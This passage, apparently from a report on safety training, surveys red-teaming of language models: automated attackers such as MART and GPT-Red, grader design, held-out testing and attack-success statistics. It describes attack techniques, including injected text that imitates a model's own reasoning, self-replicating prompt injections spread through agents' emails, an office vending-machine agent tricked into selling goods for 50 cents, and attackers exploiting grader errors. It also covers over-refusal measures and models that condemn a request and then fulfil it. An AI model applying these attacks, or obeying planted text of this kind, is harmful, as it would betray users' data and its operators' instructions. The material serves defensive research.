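*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for training a model to apply content rules without having them in the prompt. OpenAI later reused it for safe completions. In reinforcement learning, a judge model scores new answers against the rules. Nobody has to write target answers or rank responses for harm. The method still needs written rules and a set of prompts, each labeled by subject so that it can be matched with the right rules.

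Prompt injection needs a different grader, because an attacker might want an agent to do almost anything, from leaking a file to replying in another language. The OpenAI study *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers all these goals, so it uses a model to generate a separate test of success for each one.

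Graders in 2025 and 2026 often combine programs with models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both. The model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers based that cut-off on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

In *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teamer, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also use programs where they can, for example to check whether a model has revealed a secret number. For harmful requests, a grading model uses a rubric to measure how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Someone has to know what the most harmful answer would contain, which on many subjects requires an expert.

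### Growing attacks from a small set

Early work on automated attacks aimed to find failures, not to fix them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write inputs that drew harmful text from another, and presented this as one tool among many.

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used such attacks for training. They began with about 2,400 adversarial prompts, collected by hand and sorted by subject and style of attack. They set aside about 700 for testing and used the other 1,700 to train an attacker model to read one prompt and write another with the same subject and style. The attacker and the target model both started from the same 65-billion-parameter model.

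Each round then worked as follows:

1. The attacker reads the prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models from Llama 2 score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. Prompts that drew answers with low safety scores become training examples for the attacker.
4. Answers that score high enough on both measures become training examples for the target.

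Under these rules, the target mostly learns from attacks that it handled well, because an unsafe answer never enters its training data. In the first round, the researchers got more good answers by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, as Meta had done with context distillation. In the last round, they had the target answer each prompt several times, which gave it more chances to answer a hard prompt well.

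The results depend heavily on who judged them:

| Test prompts | Judge | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART's own test set | Reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | 85% |
| MART's own test set | People | 17.2% | 8.0% | 54% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | Reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% | 74% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | People | 12.1% | 4.9% | 60% |

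The safety reward model had also selected the training data, so the target model may have learned to give answers that the reward model scored as safe even when people would not. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because on MART's own test set the reward model also flagged fewer unsafe answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 than people did, and neither model had been trained against it. Human raters confirmed an improvement, but it was much smaller than the headline figure of 84.7%. Llama 2, which used far more human effort, gave answers that people judged unsafe on 4.2% of the same prompts, about half of MART's rate.

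MART also relied on human work beyond its 2,400 prompts. Its reward models came from the Llama 2 project, for which Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons. A developer without such ratings could not have run the same loop.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds, when only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still drew unsafe answers, too few to train on for another round. They expected that further progress would need outside red-teaming, by people or with other automated methods. An attacker trained to imitate its seed prompts can produce many more of the kinds that people gave it, but is unlikely to produce a kind that nobody included.

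### Why variety matters

A model trained on many examples of one kind of attack may learn to recognise that attack and little else. MART found this when it replaced its attacker with a method that computes a string of odd characters to add to a harmful request. These attacks drew the most harmful answers in the first round, but they stopped working well once the target had trained on them. That training did little to protect the target from attacks in ordinary language.

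OpenAI found a similar problem with attackers, which often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single model. Training an attacker against many models, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In one early run against nine models, attacks that beat one model often failed on the others.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, looked for variety in records of real users' conversations with chatbots. They extracted the tricks that users had tried and sorted them into about 5,700 groups. A model then combined several tricks at a time to disguise plain harmful requests. The resulting dataset has about 262,000 examples of four types, shown here with invented examples based on the clerk's record:

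| Type | Number | Invented example | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and harmful | About 50,000 | A request for a message to defraud an elderly man | Decline |
| Disguised and harmful | About 83,000 | The same request inside a crime novel | Decline |
| Direct and harmless | About 50,000 | A question about how to recognise such a message | Help |
| Harmless, but worded like an attack | About 79,000 | A request for the novel's con man to cancel dinner by text | Help |

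The fourth type applies the remedy for over-refusal on a large scale by giving a model thousands of elaborate requests that it should grant. Jiang and colleagues got the best balance of safety and helpfulness from training on all four types. Training only on direct requests gave weaker protection against disguised ones.

These studies all found that narrow attacks produce narrow protection, but none of them changed only the variety of the attacks. The odd strings in the MART comparison differed from its other attacks in style and quality as well as variety. Kang and colleagues compared varied selections with random ones of the same size and found only small gains. Variety probably matters most when the alternative is a set of near-identical attacks, and less when a random sample already covers many techniques.

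For years, automated attackers had trouble producing attacks that were both new and effective. In late 2024, OpenAI wrote that they often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. By December 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, as its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. GPT-Red followed in July 2026.

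### GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. It started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The researchers built most of its exercises from ordinary tasks such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. In each exercise, GPT-Red could change only what a real attacker might control, such as one search result or a few unimportant files.

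GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and uses the result to revise it. It can also write programs that test many variations at once. When it submits a final attack, automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the limits on what GPT-Red may change. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task from the point where it encounters the attack.

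The attacker earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. Requiring the defender to finish the task discourages it from ignoring everything it reads to stay safe, which would be an agent's version of over-refusal. Training updates both models, so the attacker has to find new methods whenever the defender learns to resist its current ones.

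To test whether training the attacker helped, Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the attacker trained alongside it improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. This is good evidence that an adapting attacker provides better training data than a fixed one, at least for direct prompt injection, where the attack comes in the user's own message.

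OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The company had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red for each new model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. In one set of attacks, the planted text imitates the model's reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

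OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure mostly measures resistance to an attacker used in training. Resistance to injections planted in outside material ranged from just over 50% to 89% when OpenAI tested on attacks, tasks and an entire field of work that it had kept out of training. OpenAI deliberately made that test hard by training on the weaker half of one set of attacks and testing on the stronger half. It has since also used an automated red-teamer to train GPT-6 Astra, with held-out attacks for testing.

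### The comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the system, argues that human exercises produce valuable attacks but "cannot generate the volume and diversity of adversarial data needed" for training. In its main comparison, which used scenarios from the prize competition described earlier, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%.

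Both sides faced the same scenarios and the same target, and GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios, but most other conditions differed. GPT-5.1 entered the competition only for its last wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. Entrants could switch among 13 anonymous models whenever they liked, while GPT-Red attacked only GPT-5.1 in every scenario. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1.

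Human entrants and GPT-Red could both revise their attacks after seeing how a model responded, but GPT-Red could use a program to run hundreds of variations, and its tool can return more information than entrants saw. OpenAI didn't match the two sides for time or number of attempts. Their incentives also differed, since entrants competed for prizes and might win nothing, while OpenAI had trained GPT-Red to succeed at this kind of task.

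Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had a single try and no access to the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tries. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from repeated access to the target and partly from its training as an attacker.

The percentages are slightly unclear because the announcement counts scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the paper describes the same comparison as an average success rate. If a person broke a scenario once in a hundred tries, it would count as a success on the first measure but as a 1% success rate on the second. The human attacks also had to go unnoticed by the user, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red's did too.

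The comparison supports OpenAI's point about volume. The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in three weeks, while a company can generate as many as its computing budget allows. The comparison also suggests that people testing agents part-time will miss many attacks that a machine can find. It doesn't show how a group of skilled people would do if they had the same tools and were paid by the hour to work through every scenario.

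The evidence on diversity is weaker. OpenAI judged the range of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them, and did not compare the number of kinds it found with the number human attackers found. The competition's entrants already commonly imitated a model's reasoning, which OpenAI presents as a new class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Dziemian and colleagues identified this strategy in 13,878 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of their 27 strategies, at 4.3%.

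All of this concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns, and attacks that use images. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover multi-turn and image attacks. The 84% figure is therefore not evidence that a model can replace the biologists who attacked GPT-5, or the retired bank clerk who built up her attack slowly through the plot of a novel.

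### What people still supply

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) provides some older evidence for this. It reports that expert red-teamers, using conversations of several turns, broke defences that had stopped nearly all automated attacks. But those automated attacks used a single turn, so the comparison didn't include automated attacks of the kind the people used. Present-day attack models can also hold a conversation if their developers train them to.

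Automated red-teamers can also find attacks their developers didn't expect. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the planted instruction into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against these attacks. Human researchers had described such worms in 2024, but GPT-Red found examples that worked against much stronger models.

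OpenAI also sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it search for variations. One human idea can then supply thousands of training examples, which makes the first example of a new trick more valuable to the developer, while yet another rewording of an old one adds almost nothing. Developers should therefore pay external red-teamers for new tricks, since paying per attack rewards producing variations, which a model can do cheaply.

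People also have to define the threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and what counts as harm. In one demonstration, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another costly product and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. But people had chosen those three goals and built the simulation in which GPT-Red practised.

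Models can also suggest goals for attackers, and in 2024 OpenAI found that more capable models did this better. Its examples were how to steal a car and how to build a bomb, which most people would think to list. An attacker rewarded for reaching a stated goal seems unlikely to have found GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, which red-teamers discovered even though nobody had made it a goal.

Expert judgement is also hard to replace, because a model grading answers about chemical weapons needs a description of a dangerous answer, and an error in that description affects every score. Constitutional AI offers some evidence that models can judge harm. It tested models on 438 pairs of responses and found that large ones approached the performance of reward models trained on human ratings, especially when they reasoned first. The pairs tested general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, however,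 not whether a synthesis would work. Current models know far more and may notice a missing step in a recipe that a tired rater would overlook, but a developer still needs specialists to find out how far to trust a grader on such a subject, even if those specialists check only a few hundred answers.

Covering many languages and cultures is easier than judging the responses. GPT-Red's exercises included a wider mix of languages than earlier collections, and a model can easily translate an attack into dozens more. A leaked password is a failure in any language, but whether a flattering stereotype is insulting depends on who hears it. Weidinger and colleagues found that members of the targeted group noticed some things that outsiders missed. Neither MART nor GPT-Red tested for this. Human raters can miss such things too, as the American hotline number shows, unless the developer recruits them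 from the places where people will use the model.

Automated graders need checking, because an attacker trained against a grader will learn to exploit its mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the rules forbade the defender to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker's prompt called for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. If such errors stay in the data, a defender could learn to avoid Chinese to satisfy a rule about emojis.

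Errors also affect the final tests. When OpenAI ran the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person who read the transcript found that the attack had failed.

People make grading errors too. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, while a program that checks for a leaked password gives the same result every time. But a grader that consistently errs in one direction does more damage in training than raters who make scattered mistakes, because reinforcement learning will repeatedly exploit the error. Human ratings may be most useful for the attacks that the grader scores as most successful, where a trained attacker is most likely to have found a fault in the grader instead of in the model.

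## Testing whether the training worked

A model can pass a test on its training prompts by memorising them. The developer therefore needs to know whether someone who contributed nothing to the training data can still get the model to write a scam text message, and how much work that would take.

### From repeated prompts to fresh attackers

Tests of this are stronger the further they move from the training data:

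| Test | Example based on the clerk's record | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts again | Her conversation, word for word | This failure has not come back |
| Reworded prompts | Her conversation in Spanish, or with a voicemail in place of the text message | The model learned more than the exact words |
| Held-out attacks of a known type | Another person's crime story, written to get a forged invoice | Training covers the fiction disguise for similar requests |
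| A held-out attacker | Attacks by a person or program that supplied no training data | Training carries over to someone else's habits |
| Fresh people free to adapt | New red-teamers who read each refusal and try something else | Finding a new failure takes more time or skill than before |

The weak tests take little effort and are worth running first. If a model still complies with the clerk's own prompt after training on it, that is enough to show that the training failed.

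The last step matters because a stored prompt doesn't change after a refusal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. Fixed disguises for a request rarely worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that a program revised over several rounds.

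### How a bad split inflates the score

When developers set aside a random fifth of their prompts for testing, near-copies of the same attack will often end up in both the training and test sets. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, one entrant wrote 63 control-panel attacks. A random split would put about 50 of them in the training set and 13 in the test set. A model that had learned only to spot the control panel would then resist all 13 test attacks, which were supposed to be new to it.

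Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test attacks closely resemble attacks in the training set. The model resists 98% of those 800 and 60% of the other 200, or 784 and 120 attacks, for a score of 90.4%. If the developer had split the data so that no attacker or trick appeared in both the training and test sets, the same model would have scored about 60%. The lower score better predicts how the model will do against a new attacker.

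Splitting the data by attacker alone may not be enough, since red-teamers copy one another and often start from the same list of examples. A stricter test splits by method. For example, the developer leaves every attack that uses fiction out of training and tests the model on those. But then the model never trains on some of the best data. The developer could run the split as an experiment and then train the released model on everything, though the test result would then come from a different model.

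Another way to keep the training and test sets separate is to write the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for several tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions on its work as an agent, but does not report doing so for its jailbreak tests.

Held-out sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time the team adjusts the training in response to the score, it favours changes that happen to suit those prompts. After enough rounds, the prompts have influenced the model even though it never trained on them.

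### Time to find a failure: two early measures

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta counted how many prompts that drew a violation each of the more than 350 red-teamers for Llama 2 wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. The average time needed to find a failure therefore rose from about 33 minutes to two and a quarter hours.

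Meta also tested each new version on prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds. On average, the new version resisted 90% of them, but the other 10% still worked even though this is the weakest test in the table.

The hourly count is a better test, but it depends on who is attacking. Red-teamers who return for a second round may have improved, which makes the model look worse, or run out of ideas, which makes it look better. A developer can control for both by giving some of them the old model in the same round, without telling them which version they have.

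A year earlier, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, had used a similar measure in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Its system continued stories, and a classifier filtered out continuations in which someone got hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and Redwood trained the classifier on those that it did miss. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

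After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary story text, so the gain didn't come simply from blocking more of everything.

Very low failure rates are still hard to measure directly, because a developer can pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs closely but not hundreds of millions. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* proposes two substitutes: the failure rate on examples written to cause failures, and the difficulty of finding a new failure with a particular style of attack, which the project measured by timing people. The doubled times apply only to the kinds of attack that the classifier had trained on, and 44 minutes is not long for a determined attacker.

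### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports tests at several of these levels, the lowest being regression tests on earlier jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, the company also ran new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers.

OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote them under instructions to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each subject came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates to its robustness training. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

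Comparisons with older models exaggerate a new model's advantage when the attackers have practised on the older ones. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will resist none of them and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected to score lower on the fixed set for this reason. Astra's score is therefore easier to interpret than its lead over those two models.

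OpenAI's multi-turn test is harder. Its attackers read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises, kept them out of training, and describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained on. The score depends on how much an answer could really help with the harmful request. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI calls this "promising evidence of robustness generalization". That seems a fair description of a good result against attackers developed inside the company.

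Scoring by usefulness avoids counting a vague hint and a complete recipe as the same failure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly covers the severity of jailbreaks as well as robustness to them, and treats cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm.

In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. This cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so attacks by outsiders are a better check.

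All these comparisons are between whole models. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in much more than its safety data, so its lead isn't a measure of how much any set of attacks contributed. To measure that, a developer has to train two models that differ only in whether their training included the attacks. Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to test safe completions.

### Attacks from Gray Swan's arenas

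Gray Swan, which runs the prize competitions described earlier, did the outside check on Astra. It used 1,810 prompt injections chosen from its arenas in the first months of 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that Astra was tested with safeguards switched on, so its 8.5% doesn't measure the model's training alone.

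Because people wrote these attacks, this is a test against held-out human attackers, provided that the developer has kept the attacks out of training. This condition may not hold, because after the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each participating company received the attacks on its own models. If a company trained on those attacks and then reported its score on a benchmark from the same arena, it would partly be testing its model on prompts from training. The entrants also couldn't adapt to Astra, since their attacks were already fixed.

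Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a nearly identical test with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on many different models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Against Fable 5.1, the success rate was 0.1% on the first attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, reached 4.8% within 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

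When it compares models, Anthropic leaves out those that entrants attacked during the competitions. Attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker than a rival that nobody targeted, so including those models would penalize developers for taking part.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not strictly comparable, because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differ slightly. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, they can pass it to an older Claude model to answer. This happened in 23% of the runs. The handoff hardly affected the result here, since one of 1,653 attacks succeeded against the older model and four of 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself, but it decided the result of another Anthropic test.

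### What a stronger attacker changes

That other test used Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan trains against earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged on newer ones. It makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results for both, for models that reason before they answer and without an extra layer of prompt injection detectors:

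| Model | Original attacker: successful attempts | Original attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the first attacker, but the second succeeded nine times out of ten in the same scenarios. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that test attacks should be as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the attacker was strong.

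Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. The high rates therefore exaggerate the everyday danger. Opus 5's fall in the ranking from second best to worst is harder to dismiss.

Testers also have to record which model answered each request. In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, the classifiers sent about 64% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack came from those requests, so the 56.87% figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is a good result for Fable 5.1, but the classifiers hadn't flagged those requests, so they may have contained weaker attacks.

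The rate fell to 12.80% with the prompt injection detectors switched on. That reduction benefits users, but it comes from the detectors rather than from fine-tuning. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, which is the right way to find out what the model itself has learned.

### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose that a developer tries 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is:

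(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

A model that fails on 1% of attacks has a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, chance of getting through 300 attacks without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, passing the test therefore rules out only failure rates above 1%. For *n* attacks without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a developer that wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 attacks.

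A rate of 1% may sound acceptable until people try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 14%. If a thousand people each tried 15 times, about 140 would succeed at least once, even though the model might have had no failures in the 300-attack test.

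| Success rate per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 14% | 87% |
| 5% | 54% | Over 99.9% |

Models are hard to compare when few attacks succeed. When Shade attacked through a computer's screen, it succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic treats that difference as noise.

### When attempts aren't independent

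These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but in practice they rarely are. Three hundred rewordings of the clerk's request all test the same trick. If the model has learned to handle that trick, nearly all of them will fail, and the developer will learn a lot about it but almost nothing about other tricks.

A success rate of 1% could mean that every trick works one time in a hundred, or that one trick in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who repeats one randomly chosen trick 15 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries 15 different tricks has a 15% chance. Anyone who reads about the working trick on a forum will succeed every time.

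Anthropic's results are closer to the second case. The original version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but in nine of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt in every scenario had had the same 9.26% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion.

The same clustering appears in Anthropic's browser test, which has 110 scenarios that the models were not trained on and allows ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. All 29 were in the same ten scenarios, where the attacks worked 29% of the time.

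With every safeguard on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this rules out a success rate above about 0.3% per attempt. If each scenario counts as a single trial, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

Adaptation has the opposite effect. A person who reads the refusals learns what triggers them, so the fifteenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and an estimate based on first attempts will be too low. It is more reliable to measure directly how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts, as OpenAI does with its multi-turn attackers. Publishing the share of attempts that succeed alongside the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, as Anthropic does, lets readers see how clustered the successes are.

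### Testing for over-refusal at the same time

Alongside its jailbreak tests, OpenAI plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in this comparison, gaining on one measure without getting worse on the other. OpenAI also found fewer needless warnings and judgemental remarks, which a count of refusals would miss.

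Data from outsiders may have contributed directly to this, since OpenAI drew its harmful requests from real use and attacks by human red-teamers. It built its production benchmarks around conversations that existing models did not yet handle well, so the comparison with older models has some of the same bias as the jailbreak set.

Astra can also become more cautious with accounts that OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk. Over-refusal therefore needs to be tested separately for flagged accounts, because a legitimate biologist flagged by mistake could face frequent refusals even if the rate for ordinary accounts is low.

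Anthropic tests its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused only 83.6% but helped with 99.7%. Comparing the models requires both rates, because each model did better on one of them. Each rate comes from 610 runs but only 61 different requests, so the 1.3-point gap in helpfulness may be due to chance.

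### Signs of a failed repair

A developer can test whether a model recognizes harm or only reacts to certain words by varying the harm and the wording separately. Suppose the model refuses the clerk's original request but writes the same fraud as a voicemail script, and also refuses to write the con man's text cancelling dinner with his daughter. Its refusals then depend on the wording, and the training has failed both to stop a harmful request and to allow a harmless one.

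Anthropic's election tests include a case similar to the clerk's. A tester asked for a scene from a novel in which a character makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the script for the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. A good repair of the clerk's record should produce a similar answer.

In the same tests, a user kept reframing a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time but failed in a less obvious way by describing how such a list could be put together, which Anthropic recognised might make it easier to create one. An automatic check for phrases like "I can't help" would have recorded a pass. Llama 2's red-teamers had found a cruder form of this failure in 2023, when some versions of the model called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway.

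Attacks may also start working again in longer conversations. On elections, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests and appropriately in 90% of multi-turn conversations. The two tests use different cases and standards, so length explains only some of that gap. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, which sells security products, found that closed models ranked differently on single requests than in conversations. A developer that tests only single requests could therefore pick the wrong version to release.

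Translated prompts also need a separate score for each language. A combined score, such as the one Anthropic gives for single requests about disordered eating, can stay high even if the model does badly in a language that few test prompts use.

A fix sometimes makes an attack less reliable without removing the vulnerability. Attacks from the original version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 9.26% against Fable 5.1. But with repeated attempts, they eventually succeeded in 27 scenarios against Opus 5, nearly as many as the 31 against Fable 5.1.

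Rising over-refusal is the easiest sign to misread, because the attack success rate usually falls at the same time and the training appears to be working. One way to check is to take the model from before the training and instruct it to be more cautious. If that reduces successful attacks by the same amount for the same number of wrongful refusals, the model gained nothing from training on the red-teamers' data beyond what the instruction provides.

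## What training on collected attacks cannot do

Better red-teamers, labels and tests make safety fine-tuning more effective, but even excellent ones would leave some weaknesses. The most basic is that a developer can collect only a finite number of the attacks that users could type.

### Any collection is a sample

Every set of attacks has gaps. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, never asked for malicious code. The developer therefore relies on the model to generalize to prompts that nobody collected. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why this can fail.

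They called the first "competing objectives". A language model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. One type of attack tells the model to begin its answer with eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. This attack worked on GPT-4 for seven of 32 harmful requests, compared with two when the required opening was a plain greeting and one when the requests were sent undisguised.

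The second reason, "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pre-training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 but had probably never seen a Base64 request refused, and it gave forbidden help with 34% of the requests when they were encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text. A more capable model can be easier to attack because each new ability gives people another way to phrase a request.

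Developers already knew about the harms in the 32 requests, since half came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and half from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. Yet for every request, at least one of 28 attacks got an on-topic answer from GPT-4, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request framed as role-play. But three combinations of other techniques succeeded against it on 66% to 84% of the requests.

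Collecting examples of every combination of attack techniques is hard, because 30 techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually, and presents the results as confirmation of Wei and colleagues' second reason.

Since 2023, however, developers have made safety training carry over much better to attacks it didn't include. Recent Anthropic models resist most fixed disguises and nearly all the prompt injections from Gray Swan's competitions. Wei and colleagues were right that making a model larger doesn't by itself make it safer, but the attack success rates they reported are a poor guide to current models. Their argument still implies that safety training can't guarantee a model will resist every attack. A good result on new attacks shows that similar attacks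 will seldom work, but somebody may still find a different kind that does.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A model can also learn less from a refusal than its developer intended. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much safety training had changed the model's probabilities for the next token. The change was large for the first few tokens and small for the rest.

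Those first tokens strongly affected the rest of the answer. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how it starts its answers.

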